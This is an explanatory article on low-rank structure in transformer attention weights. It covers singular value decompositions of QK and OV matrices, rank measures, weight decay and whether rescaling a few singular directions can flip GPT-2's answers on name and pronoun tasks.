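# Low-rank structure in attention weights, and whether editing a few singular directions can flip a model's behaviour

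## What attention matrices compute and what a singular direction is

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Information moves between tokens only through attention heads, small units that run in parallel in each layer. Two matrices describe what a head does. One determines which tokens the head draws information from, and the other determines what it copies from them. Linear algebra can split either matrix into a short list of one-dimensional parts, called singular directions, each with a number for its strength. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, have found that rescaling a handful of these parts, without retraining, can sometimes change a model's answer. They are much less sure how much of a model's behaviour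 such edits can control, and whether a direction's strength predicts the effect of editing it.

Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 Small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 heads each. It is tiny by present standards but useful because researchers already know what many of its heads do.

### From the residual stream to an attention score

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, which in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers. The vector starts as an embedding of the token plus an embedding of its position. Every layer then adds its output, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the starting embeddings and the outputs of the earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers affect one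 another only by writing to it and reading from it. Attention layers carry information across positions and alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on one position at a time. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary.

The 768 coordinates of the residual stream are not special. If we rotated the stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So it makes sense to look for meaningful directions in the stream instead of inspecting its coordinates one by one.

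A head works on the stream in a few steps. Write x for the residual vector at a position, as a row. The head multiplies the vector at the current position by a weight matrix W_Q to get a query, and the vector at each position it can see (the current one and those before it) by W_K to get a key. The attention score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of query and key:

score = (x_query W_Q)(x_key W_K)ᵀ = x_query · W_Q W_Kᵀ · x_keyᵀ = x_query · QK · x_keyᵀ

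The single matrix QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ gives the score directly from two residual vectors, without a separate query and key. In practice, the head also divides this score by the square root of the head dimension (√64 = 8 in GPT-2 Small).

Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the weights unchanged. The effect of a given change also depends on the original scores. If a head chooses between two tokens and the first leads by 2, it gets 88% of the attention, and cutting the lead to 1 reduces that to 73%. If the first leads by 6, the same cut reduces its share from 99.8% to 99.3%, which would have almost no effect on most later computation. Even when we know exactly how an edit to a QK matrix changes the scores,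 we therefore can't predict its effect on attention without knowing the original scores.

With the weights in hand, the head multiplies each visible vector by a third matrix, W_V, to get a value, averages the values using the weights, and multiplies the result by W_O to write it back into the stream. Since all of this is linear, the order can change:

output = Σ weight_j (x_j W_V) W_O = (Σ weight_j x_j) · OV, with OV = W_V W_O

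So the head's output is an attention-weighted average of its inputs, multiplied by one matrix. Elhage and colleagues conclude that which tokens a head attends to and what it copies from them are separable. They imagine running the model once, recording every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In a model made only of attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens (leaving aside the normalisation step described below). But when an OV matrix is actually edited, the attention patterns are free to change. A later head may read an earlier head's output as part of its query or key, so changing what one head copies can alter which tokens another attends to.

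Layer normalisation and bias terms complicate the formulas in real models but don't invalidate them. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation to rescale each residual vector before passing it to a layer. Elhage and colleagues fold all of this step except a scale factor, which varies from token to token, into the neighbouring weights. Queries, keys and values also have constant bias terms. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) absorbs these by appending a 1 to each input vector and extending the matrices with entries that multiply this 1.

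### Why the matrices have low rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that it can pass through. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors. In GPT-2 Small, W_Q and W_K are each 768 by 64, because each head works with queries and keys of only 64 numbers, the head dimension. Multiplied out, QK is a 768 by 768 matrix with 589,824 entries, yet its rank is at most 64. The same holds for OV, where the signal has to squeeze through a 64-number value on its way from one residual vector to another. (With biases folded in, the bound for OV becomes 65.)

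The residual vector can therefore change along at least 704 of 768 independent directions without affecting what a given OV matrix writes. This follows from the architecture, so it is true even before training. We have to measure whether a trained head concentrates most of its strength in a few of the remaining directions, of which there are at most 64.

These products are useful for analysis because many different pairs W_Q and W_K give the same QK, and only the product affects the model's behaviour. Nobody runs a model with them because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, that would be far less efficient than keeping the thin factors separate.

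### The singular value decomposition

Any matrix W of rank r is a sum of r simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

This is the singular value decomposition, or SVD. The u's are vectors of length one, perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The singular values σ are positive and ordered from largest to smallest. A singular direction is one term, the pair u and v with its σ.

For an OV matrix, the formula gives the output for an input x as a sum of terms σ(x·u)v. The dot product x·u, called the activation along u, measures how much of the input lies in that direction. The head multiplies this activation by σ and writes the result along v. In a QK matrix, each direction contributes σ(x_query·u)(x_key·v) to the attention score, so u applies to the query and v to the key.

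A two-dimensional case shows the pieces at work. Let W have the rows (6, 4) and (8, −3). Its SVD is

- σ₁ = 10, with u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₁ = (1, 0)
- σ₂ = 5, with u₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and v₂ = (0, 1)

The first term is the matrix with rows (6, 0) and (8, 0), the second has rows (0, 4) and (0, −3), and they add up to W. For the input x = (1, 0), the activation along u₁ is 0.6, which gives 6 along v₁, and the activation along u₂ is 0.8, which gives 4 along v₂. The output is (6, 4), the same as multiplying x by W directly.

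The effect of editing a singular direction depends on its singular value σ, on how active the direction is for the inputs in question, and on what the rest of the model does with v, so σ alone doesn't determine the effect. The best argument for expecting large singular values to matter most is a theorem about approximating matrices. Eckart and Young proved that, among all matrices of rank k, the sum of the first k terms is the closest to W, measured by the squared differences between entries. In the example, the first term alone accounts for 80% of the total squared size of W (100 out of 125). But this doesn't measure how closely the model's behaviour is preserved. The input (0.8, −0.6) has no activation along u₁, so its whole output comes from the weaker direction. For the input (1, 0), suppose the model's choice between two answers depends on the sign of the second output coordinate. Reversing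 the weaker direction turns (6, 4) into (6, −4) and flips the answer, while rescaling the stronger direction cannot change that coordinate.

The signs of u and v are arbitrary as a pair, because reversing both leaves the term unchanged. Activations can also be negative, so the same direction can push the output towards one answer on some inputs and towards a different one on others.

Notation differs between papers. Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, so their OV matrix is W_O W_V and the input enters from the right, which swaps the roles of u and v. Ahmad and colleagues use row vectors, as do all the formulas here. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, keep the name OV but mention in a footnote that their code multiplies in the other order. They also number layers, heads and directions from zero, so head 8.10 is the eleventh head of the ninth layer, and 8.10.1 is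 that head's direction with the second-largest singular value, σ₂ in the numbering above.

### What it means to steer along a direction

Steering means changing a model's behaviour without retraining it, by altering its activations or weights along chosen directions. Singular directions can be used for either. A weight edit multiplies the singular value σ by a factor c. A factor of 0 removes the direction, 2 doubles its contribution, and −1 reverses it. For an OV matrix, this changes the output for an input x by (c − 1)σ(x·u)v, so the output stays the same if x has no component along u. Merullo and colleagues set one singular value to zero, then split the matrix back into two thin factors so that the model can run.

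The alternative is to edit the activations, for instance by adding a fixed multiple of v to the residual stream. This affects every input alike, whether or not the head would have used v. In some experiments, Merullo and colleagues replace a head's entire output with a chosen multiple of v, which bypasses the head's own attention. If such an edit works, that is evidence that later layers respond to v, but weaker evidence that the head normally writes v to the residual stream.

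### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 Small adds position information to the residual stream at the start, so a single QK matrix serves every pair of positions. Many later models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes RoPE as a core component of modern transformers.

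RoPE leaves the residual stream alone and acts on the queries and keys. It groups their coordinates into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*, a 2021 post by an open research group, gives the intuition. A dot product depends on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them. Move both tokens ten places along and both vectors turn by the same amount, so the angle stays as it was. Only the distance between the tokens is left in the score. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) works this out for one pair of coordinates: rotating the query by mθ and the key by nθ has the same effect on the score as putting a single rotation by (n − m)θ between them. For a whole head, then,

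score = x_query · W_Q R(n − m) W_Kᵀ · x_keyᵀ

where R(n − m) is a 64 by 64 matrix of such rotations if the head dimension is 64. The rank bound survives, because a rotation destroys no information. But the head no longer has one QK matrix. It has a different one for every distance, in general with its own singular directions.

How much this matters depends on the pair, because the pairs rotate at very different speeds. With the classic settings, the fastest of the 32 pairs turns by one radian per token and completes a rotation in about six tokens, while the slowest takes about 47,000. Suppose a query and a key match perfectly in one plane and contribute +1 to the score at distance zero. At a distance of three tokens, the fastest pair would contribute −0.99 and the slowest still almost exactly +1. An edit to a fast pair could therefore raise attention at one distance and lower it at another.

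One workaround is to take the singular directions from the matrix at distance zero, W_Q W_Kᵀ. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) does this in an experiment with RoPE, where the model represented position-independent features in the high-numbered dimension pairs. These pairs rotate slowly, so the approximation is most accurate for them. OV matrices don't have this problem because RoPE isn't applied to the values.

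### Two test tasks

Most of the flipping experiments need a prompt with two candidate answers, so that the effect of an edit can be measured with a single number, the logit difference. This is the score of the right answer minus the score of the other answer. Most of these prompts come from two tasks.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is Mary, the name that occurs only once. The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the two names, or odds of about 35 to 1, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy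 for the same model on its own run of the task, so the 99.3% figure may not hold in other work. The difference matters because any count of flipped answers depends on how many were right to begin with.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads, of which two groups matter most for the work on singular directions. The name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) act at the end of the prompt, where they attend to the names and copy them. On average, 59% of their attention goes to Mary. The S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) act at the same position in earlier layers. They attend mainly to the second "John", the repeated subject that the S stands for, and write a signal that enters the name mover heads' queries and steers their attention away from John. In matrix terms, the OV matrices of the S-inhibition heads write along directions that the QK matrices of the name mover heads read.

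The inhibition signal has two parts, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first occurred, and position has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues separated the two parts by taking the inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences and pasting them into the original run. Inverting both parts changed the mean logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured John about as strongly as it had favoured Mary. This required replacing the full output of four heads, whose OV matrices have up to 256 singular directions in total. Editing singular directions is an attempt to get the same result by changing far fewer of them.

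Removal is harder to interpret than replacement on this task. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they call backup name movers, did the copying instead. So a small effect after removing a direction doesn't prove that the model wasn't using it.

The second task is gender pronouns, which Ahmad and colleagues take from earlier work by Mathwin and others. The correct next word after the prompt "So David is a really great friend, isn't" is "he", and the logit difference compares the logits of "he" and "she". Ahmad and colleagues flip the pronouns by rescaling single directions. A mover head that copied the name would not help in this task, since neither pronoun appears in the prompt. The model has to get from "David" to "he" using something it learned about the name in training.

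## Measuring how low-rank the matrices are

Researchers who call attention matrices low-rank may mean any of three things. The first is that the head dimension caps the rank, at 64 in GPT-2 Small, which follows from the architecture and needs no measurement. The second is that a trained head has most of its strength in a few of the directions the cap allows, which we can check by computing the singular values of its weights. The third is that real text activates only a few directions, whatever the weights look like, which we can check by running text through the model.

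A head could have 64 equal singular values, and so no dominant direction in its weights, while the queries and keys from any given page varied along only two or three directions. If a few directions dominate the weights, we can find candidates for editing without running the model. If only the queries and keys are limited to a few directions, we need data to find candidates, and the useful directions may change from one text to the next.

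### Counting directions

The simplest measure is the share of squared singular values. The top k directions of a matrix hold the share

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

If a matrix has singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1, their squares are 100, 25, 4 and 1, which add up to 130. The top direction accounts for 77% of that total, and the top two account for 96%. If this were an OV matrix and its inputs were equally active in every direction, the top two directions would also produce 96% of its average squared output. Real inputs are more active in some directions than others, so the share describes only the weights.

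Stable rank is the sum of the same squares divided by the largest one, here 130/100 = 1.3. It equals 1 if one direction has all the strength, and r if all r directions are equally strong.

A third measure uses entropy. Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get proportions pᵢ, and define the effective rank as

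exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

In the example, the proportions are 0.56, 0.28, 0.11 and 0.06, the entropy is 1.09, and the effective rank is about 3.0. That is more than twice the stable rank, partly because this formula doesn't square the singular values. Computing the proportions from squared values would give an effective rank of 1.9.

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) uses a stricter measure called pseudo-rank, which is the fraction of the singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 95% of their plain sum. In the example, the top three values reach only 17/18 of the sum, or 94%, so all four are needed and the matrix has full pseudo-rank.

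| Measure | 10, 5, 2, 1 | Four equal values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squared strength in the top direction | 77% | 25% |
| Directions needed for 90% of squared strength | 2 | 4 |
| Stable rank | 1.3 | 4 |
| Entropy effective rank | 3.0 | 4 |
| Directions needed for 95% of the plain sum | 4 | 4 |

One researcher could call this matrix nearly rank one and another could call it full rank, both from correct calculations. This explains some of the apparent disagreement about trained models.

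### Query-key matrices

The clearest case of a dominant direction comes from a toy model. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They multiplied the token embeddings into the QK matrix to get a 64 by 64 table of scores, one for each pair of query and key tokens. The residual stream had 32 dimensions, so this table could have had rank 32. On average, its first singular value was about 7,800 and its second about 13, so the first direction accounted for more than 99.99% of the sum of the squared singular values.

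One direction dominates because, to find the maximum, the head only has to score larger numbers higher, whatever the query is. The query side of this direction is almost the same for all 64 tokens, and the key side rises steadily with the number. Raising the key by one adds about 1.24 to the score, which multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. But the table includes the embeddings, so the measurement covers the inputs as well as the weights, and we can't infer from it how concentrated the QK matrix would be on its own.

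In language models, where a head has to handle many kinds of text, the weights look quite different. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, computed two spectra for each head. The first is the spectrum of the QK matrix. For the second, Lee ran 256 tokens of text through the model, put the head's scores in a 256 by 256 matrix, subtracted each query's average score (which doesn't change the softmax output) and took the SVD. The table gives the median number of directions, across heads, needed for 90% of the squared strength.

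| Model | Head dimension | QK matrix | Scores on real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 64 | 49 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 10 |

If all singular values were equal, it would take 58 directions out of 64, or 116 out of 128. Lee describes the QK spectra as flat, which is a slight overstatement. The top ten directions hold 33% of the squared strength in GPT-2, about twice their share in a flat spectrum, and 42% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Still, the top direction holds only 4% to 6% in each of the five models, so a few directions do not dominate the weights of a typical QK matrix. These figures are medians, which can hide unusual heads. It is also unclear how many heads they cover, because the abstract gives 5,888 but the numbers for the separate models add up to 2,928.

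The scores are far more concentrated. On any one text, between 2 and 11 directions reach the 90% mark, and Lee concludes that the low rank comes from language and not from the weights. But some of the concentration may have little to do with what the queries contain. If every query in a text prefers the same few keys, that preference produces a single strong direction, as it does in the toy model. This could partly explain why the first direction alone accounts for 72% of the squared scores in GPT-2.

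An approximation that captures 90% of the squared scores can preserve less than 90% of the behaviour. Lee kept only the top ten directions of each score table and recomputed the attention weights. In a typical row, 15% to 23% of the attention moved to different tokens, and in the worst rows 45% to 66% did. Even with 20 directions, typical rows were off by 9% to 15%. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so small errors in the scores of the most attended tokens can become large errors in attention.

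Lee also argues that the few active directions change with every context, which would rule out choosing them once from the weights. The experiment supports this only indirectly. Across five texts, from Shakespeare to Darwin, the number of directions varied by at most one, but Lee does not report whether the directions were the same in each text.

### Output-value matrices

A GPT-2 OV matrix has 768 singular values, but its rank is at most 64, so all values after the 64th are zero apart from rounding error. The first 64 fall roughly exponentially, to about 0.6, with no break between a few important directions and the rest. A log-scale plot of all 768 hides this decline, because the drop after the 64th value is so large that the first 64 look flat. If such a spectrum started at 10, it would take 26 of the 64 directions to reach 90% of the squared strength. That would be more concentrated than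 the median QK matrix in GPT-2, but still spread over more than a few directions.

When singular values fall off slowly, the individual directions are also less well defined. If two singular values are equal, we can rotate u₁ and u₂ within their plane, rotate v₁ and v₂ the same way, and get an equally valid SVD. If they are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can mix the two directions. For example, if a 2 by 2 matrix has 5.1 and 5.0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries turns its singular directions by 32 degrees. With 10 and 5 on the diagonal, the same change turns them by about 1 degree. The OV singular values in GPT-2 are probably far enough apart to avoid serious mixing, but the QK values are closer together, so their directions mix more easily. A researcher who edits "the twentieth singular direction" of a QK matrix may be editing a somewhat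 arbitrary mixture of neighbouring directions.

Garbers and Oh measured how weight matrices change with depth in eleven GPT-2-style models of different sizes, trained on English, Russian, Chinese and several other languages. Effective rank fell in the last few layers, most of all in the two matrices that write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix W_O and the second MLP matrix. The total size of both grew almost linearly with depth. Effective rank fell less in the query, key and value weights, which they measured together.

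Garbers and Oh measured W_O for a whole layer, with all its heads stacked together, so their results don't establish that each late head writes along only a few directions. The layer's spectrum could narrow because several heads write in the same direction, or because one head has much larger weights than the others, without any single OV matrix becoming more concentrated. They also read the trend mainly from curves normalised for each model, which show where effective rank falls better than how far it falls.

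Garbers and Oh then tested whether the shape of a spectrum is useful on its own. They trained a new model from random weights whose singular values imitated those of trained models. Its final perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 22.2, or 21.9 after they adjusted the overall scale, compared with 21.7 from a standard random start. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little, but there is no sign of a benefit. They suggest that reusing what a trained model has learned takes more than its singular values, since these don't specify the directions they belong to.

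### Comparing trained weights with random ones

Even a matrix of random numbers has larger and smaller singular values, so a sloping spectrum doesn't show that training strengthened some directions over others. The Marchenko–Pastur law, from random matrix theory, provides a baseline. If a large m by n matrix, with m no greater than n, has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, its singular values lie between s√n(1 − √(m/n)) and s√n(1 + √(m/n)). For a 768 by 768 matrix with s = 0.02, the range is 0 to about 1.1. A singular value of 3 would be a sign of learning because it is well above this range, but a value of 0.1 could occur without any training.

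Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with this baseline. The query, key and value matrices had singular values well above the random range, while those of W_O mostly stayed inside it. The results also varied with depth. In Pythia, the value matrix of block 20 had many more large singular values than that of block 2. Directions outside the range tended to line up with the main directions in which the layer's inputs varied, while those inside it mostly didn't. The strong directions in these matrices therefore seem to reflect the data.

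This appears to conflict with the narrowing of W_O that Garbers and Oh found. Both results could hold if the narrowing happens only near the end of the network, or mainly in GPT-2-style models. Neither result shows what the OV matrices look like. Staats and colleagues analysed whole-layer matrices rather than the products for single heads, and a random-looking W_O multiplied by a structured W_V still gives a structured OV matrix.

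To test which parts of the spectrum matter, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of Pythia's matrices into ten equal groups by size, then zeroed one group at a time in every matrix of a given type. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most. In the query, key and value matrices, removing the other groups also raised perplexity, but the increase shrank as the singular values got smaller. Here, at least, a direction's singular value was a fair guide to its importance for predicting ordinary text.

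In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values hurt the model more than removing groups from the middle. The 2025 conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* makes this a central point and reports clear departures from randomness at both ends of the spectrum. Within attention, the evidence for the small end comes mainly from Llama's key and value matrices, which are not square. Staats and colleagues think the shape is the reason. A random square matrix already has many singular values close to zero, so a small one carries no information. In a random matrix that isn't square, all the singular values start well above zero, and training can make one direction unusually weak relative to the rest.

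Fine-tuning can make weak directions more important. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made little difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They removed these values from the attention and MLP matrices together, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from attention.

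A matrix that looks random can still be essential to a network. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, then removed singular values making up 80% of the total in those layers. The classifier fell to random guessing because its later layers had learned to rely on the details of the random ones. In a network with all its layers trained, the same removal lowered accuracy only from 53.5% to 50%.

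### Weight decay as a cause of low rank

Most language models are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In an ordinary matrix, this shrinks all the singular values proportionally and doesn't change the effective rank. Attention heads are different because they store QK and OV as products of two thin matrices, and the decay acts on those matrices rather than on their product.

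The strength σ of a singular direction in an OV matrix is a product ab, with a in W_V and b in W_O. Weight decay acts roughly like a penalty of ½(a² + b²). For a given σ, this penalty is smallest when a = b = √σ, where it equals σ. Added up over all directions, it equals the sum of the singular values, or the nuclear norm. The gradient of this penalty with respect to σ stays constant as a direction weakens, whereas the gradient of a penalty on σ² would shrink, so weight decay can reduce weak directions all the way to zero.

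Kobayashi and colleagues proved that this holds beyond the simple case. Given the rank bound, a squared penalty on the factors gives the same local minima as a nuclear norm penalty on their product, and in an idealised version of training the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially. They also solved a two-layer linear network exactly. If the best fit without a penalty has strengths of 10, 5, 2 and 1, a penalty of 1.5 reduces the trained product's strengths to 8.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0. A single matrix with the same penalty would have strengths of 4, 2, 0.8 and 0.4, all shrunk by the same factor.

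Language models use a different optimiser from the one in the proofs, so Kobayashi and colleagues tested the effect by training 125-million-parameter models. Stronger weight decay lowered the pseudo-rank of both QK and OV, and the common setting of 0.1 already reduced it noticeably. In the released weights of Llama 2 7B, they found that matching rows of W_Q and W_K had nearly equal lengths, as the theory predicts. This suggests that weight decay pushed those matrices towards low rank too, though it isn't a measurement of rank.

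Newer experiments found that weight decay had a weaker effect at its usual setting. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained versions of OLMo-2-1B with different amounts of weight decay and compared QK with OV in layers 5 and 15. At the default of 0.1, both had nearly full pseudo-rank, as they did in the fully trained public model. At 1.0, the pseudo-rank of QK fell by about half, while that of OV stayed close to full. In smaller Llama-2-style models, the pseudo-rank of OV hardly changed up to 1.0, then collapsed at stronger settings, along with the model's performance. Weight decay therefore explains low rank in QK matrices better than in OV matrices, and at ordinary settings it may not reduce the rank of either by much.

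Nearly full pseudo-rank means that most singular values are far from zero, but they can still differ in size. For example, a matrix with singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1 has full pseudo-rank. Together with Lee's measurements, this makes it hard to argue that a few directions dominate the QK weights of modern language models in general. There is less evidence for OV weights, but it suggests the same conclusion. Their singular values fall off noticeably in GPT-2, but larger models show little sign of collapse to a few directions.

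Training on some tasks may produce low rank for other reasons. In *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025) derived the full singular value distribution of the query-key map for one head trained on synthetic tasks. Their theory predicts low-rank structure and isolated large singular values. When the strengths in the target follow a power law, the head learns them in sequence. They report qualitative agreement with more realistic transformers, which is a weaker result than predicting a language model's spectrum.

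### Removing directions that inputs don't use

A direction with a large singular value in a QK matrix has no effect on attention if all the keys have the same activation along it. If σ is 10 and every key has an activation of 3, the direction adds the same amount to all of a given query's scores, and softmax cancels it. A direction with σ = 1 along which the keys range from −2 to 2 would affect attention more.

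Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, built a measure around this. They run a small sample of data through the model and score each direction of a QK matrix by

importance = σ · √(variance of x·u × variance of x·v)

where the variances are across tokens. They then keep the smallest set of directions that holds a chosen share of the total importance, and delete the rest without retraining.

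RoBERTa-base, a BERT-like model, scored 83.01 on a question-answering test before truncation. Keeping 90%, 80% and 70% of the importance in its last four layers left an average of 49, 38 and 29 directions out of 64, and the model scored 83.24, 83.09 and 82.85. More than half of the directions in these layers were therefore close to useless for this task. Applying the same 70% threshold to the middle four layers cut the score to about 52.

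Choosing directions by singular value alone worked much worse. On a second question-answering test, the intact model scored 70.81. Truncating the middle four layers using the importance measure reduced the score to 59.77, while ranking by σ reduced it to 20.73 despite keeping about ten more directions per head. In an image classifier the difference was under one percentage point, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the model and the layer. Still, the RoBERTa result is a strong reason not to assume that a head uses the directions with the largest singular values.

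Llama-2-7B showed a similar contrast between layers. Truncating layers 8 to 11 raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.58, while truncating layers 4 to 7 raised it to 8.11. Llama uses rotary position embedding, so Sanyal and colleagues approximated the directions with those of the QK matrix at distance zero. They conclude that the most redundant layers are early or in the middle for classification and text generation, and late for question answering and image segmentation.

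That conclusion needs some care, because the layers they single out aren't always those with the most unused directions. In the image classifier ViT-B, counting unused directions was not enough to tell which layers could lose them safely. The 90% threshold removed over three times as much computation from layers 0 to 2 as from layers 6 to 8, so by their own measure the first layers had more unused directions. But they chose layers 6 to 8, where accuracy after truncation was slightly higher (77.9%, against 77.2% for layers 0 to 2 and 81.1% before truncation).

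The importance formula also wrongly treats queries and keys alike. Softmax cancels a direction's effect when all the keys have the same component along it, but not when all the queries do. In that case, the direction shifts every query's attention toward the same keys. The toy transformer that finds the largest number works this way. Its one strong direction has almost no variance on the query side, so the formula would give it an importance close to zero, even though deleting it would leave the head unable to distinguish large numbers from small ones.

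## When singular vectors match features the head uses

Removing a direction that a head doesn't use is harmless, but to flip an answer, researchers have to edit directions that the head does use. Reversing a singular direction reverses everything the head passes along it, so the edit is selective only if the direction carries a single feature (a property of the input that the model represents as a direction, or a small subspace, in its activations). If one OV direction carried both the gender of a name and whether a noun is plural, an edit meant to turn "he" into "she" could also turn "is" into "are".

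In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella give two reasons why a match between singular vectors and features would be surprising. First, the SVD uses only the weights and makes no reference to what the model represents, so a match with even one feature needs an explanation. Second, singular vectors are perpendicular to one another, so they can match several features only if those features are nearly perpendicular too. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions can't arrange them all that way.

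### A toy head that looks for pairs of features

To find out when matches occur, the researchers trained a small model in which both the features and the weights are visible. Each input is a list of feature strengths. The model learns a vector for every feature, adds up the vectors of the features present to form a token, and is trained to recover the original strengths from the sum. With 20 features and 10 dimensions, some vectors have to overlap. When the model was trained on this task alone, it arranged the feature vectors in ten opposite pairs, one per dimension.

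They then added an attention head and trained it together with the rest. In the simplest case, the head had to give a high score when feature 0 was in the query token and feature 1 was in the key token, and no other pair mattered. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value. Its singular vector u pointed along feature 0, and v pointed along feature 1. The other 18 features had moved into the remaining eight dimensions, perpendicular to both.

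The same thing happened in a run with 100 features, 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest. All 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors, and pairs with higher target scores got larger singular values. In a smaller run with four pairs, the strongest pair lined up first. Its singular vector reached its final position at around step 1,500, while the feature hardly moved. The second singular vector kept shifting until about step 4,000, and then the second feature jumped to a position perpendicular to the first. This seems to happen because overlapping features are harder to reconstruct. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella prove, for a simplified two-pair case, that a penalty on overlap makes the key features perpendicular if this doesn't make attention worse.

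The singular vectors still aligned with the features when the random seed, the number of features, the head dimension or the relative weight of the two training goals changed. They did not align when each feature appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens, because the pairs then occurred too rarely for the head to learn them.

### What the theorem proves

Let the columns of X be the features that can appear in the query, and the columns of Y those that can appear in the key. The head should give a score of 1 to the pair x₁ and y₁, and 0 to every other pair. With more features than dimensions, no matrix does this exactly. The best least-squares fit is

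QK = α (Σ_X⁻¹ x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹ y₁)ᵀ, with Σ_X = XXᵀ and Σ_Y = YYᵀ

where α sets the overall scale. This matrix has rank one. Its u is proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and its v to Σ_Y⁻¹y₁. These are the original features after whitening, an operation that corrects for the way the other features crowd into some parts of the space.

By Theorem 1, if a head learns to reproduce the attention pattern of this matrix, the matrix itself is the only optimum. The loss is lowest only when the head's attention pattern matches the target pattern on every input. Two sets of scores give the same softmax output only if they differ by a constant, so the learned matrix and the original must give the same score to each difference between keys, for every query. Since the queries and these differences vary in every direction, the two matrices must be equal.

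The rank-one form in this result comes from the target, and training only has to reproduce it, so the result is narrower than it sounds. The toy experiments are better evidence that heads find rank-one solutions when the target doesn't supply them, because the targets there depended directly on which features were present.

For example, suppose the query has only two possible features, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Whitening x₁ gives the direction u = (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees from x₁ but perpendicular to x₂. A head that reads along u therefore responds to the first feature but not the second. The singular vector detects the feature, but it doesn't always point in the feature's direction.

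This matters for the choice between editing weights and editing activations. Changing the singular value of this direction affects only how the head responds to x₁. But u equals 1.25x₁ − 0.75x₂, so adding u to the residual stream would add some of x₁ and subtract some of x₂.

If the features are isotropic, meaning spread evenly in all directions, Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity matrix, so whitening changes only the lengths of vectors. The singular vectors then match x₁ and y₁ exactly.

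### Uneven and crowded features

Features in language models are spread unevenly. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella measured this unevenness in GPT-2 Small with a score that is 0 for a perfectly even spread. They used the 24,576 directions per layer learned by a sparse autoencoder as a stand-in for the true features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The scores ranged from 10 to 55, depending on the layer.

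They also prove that alignment holds under small departures from evenness, but the guarantee ends when queries and keys both score about 0.11, far below these values. Even at 0.1, it allows the singular vectors to be up to 52 degrees off.

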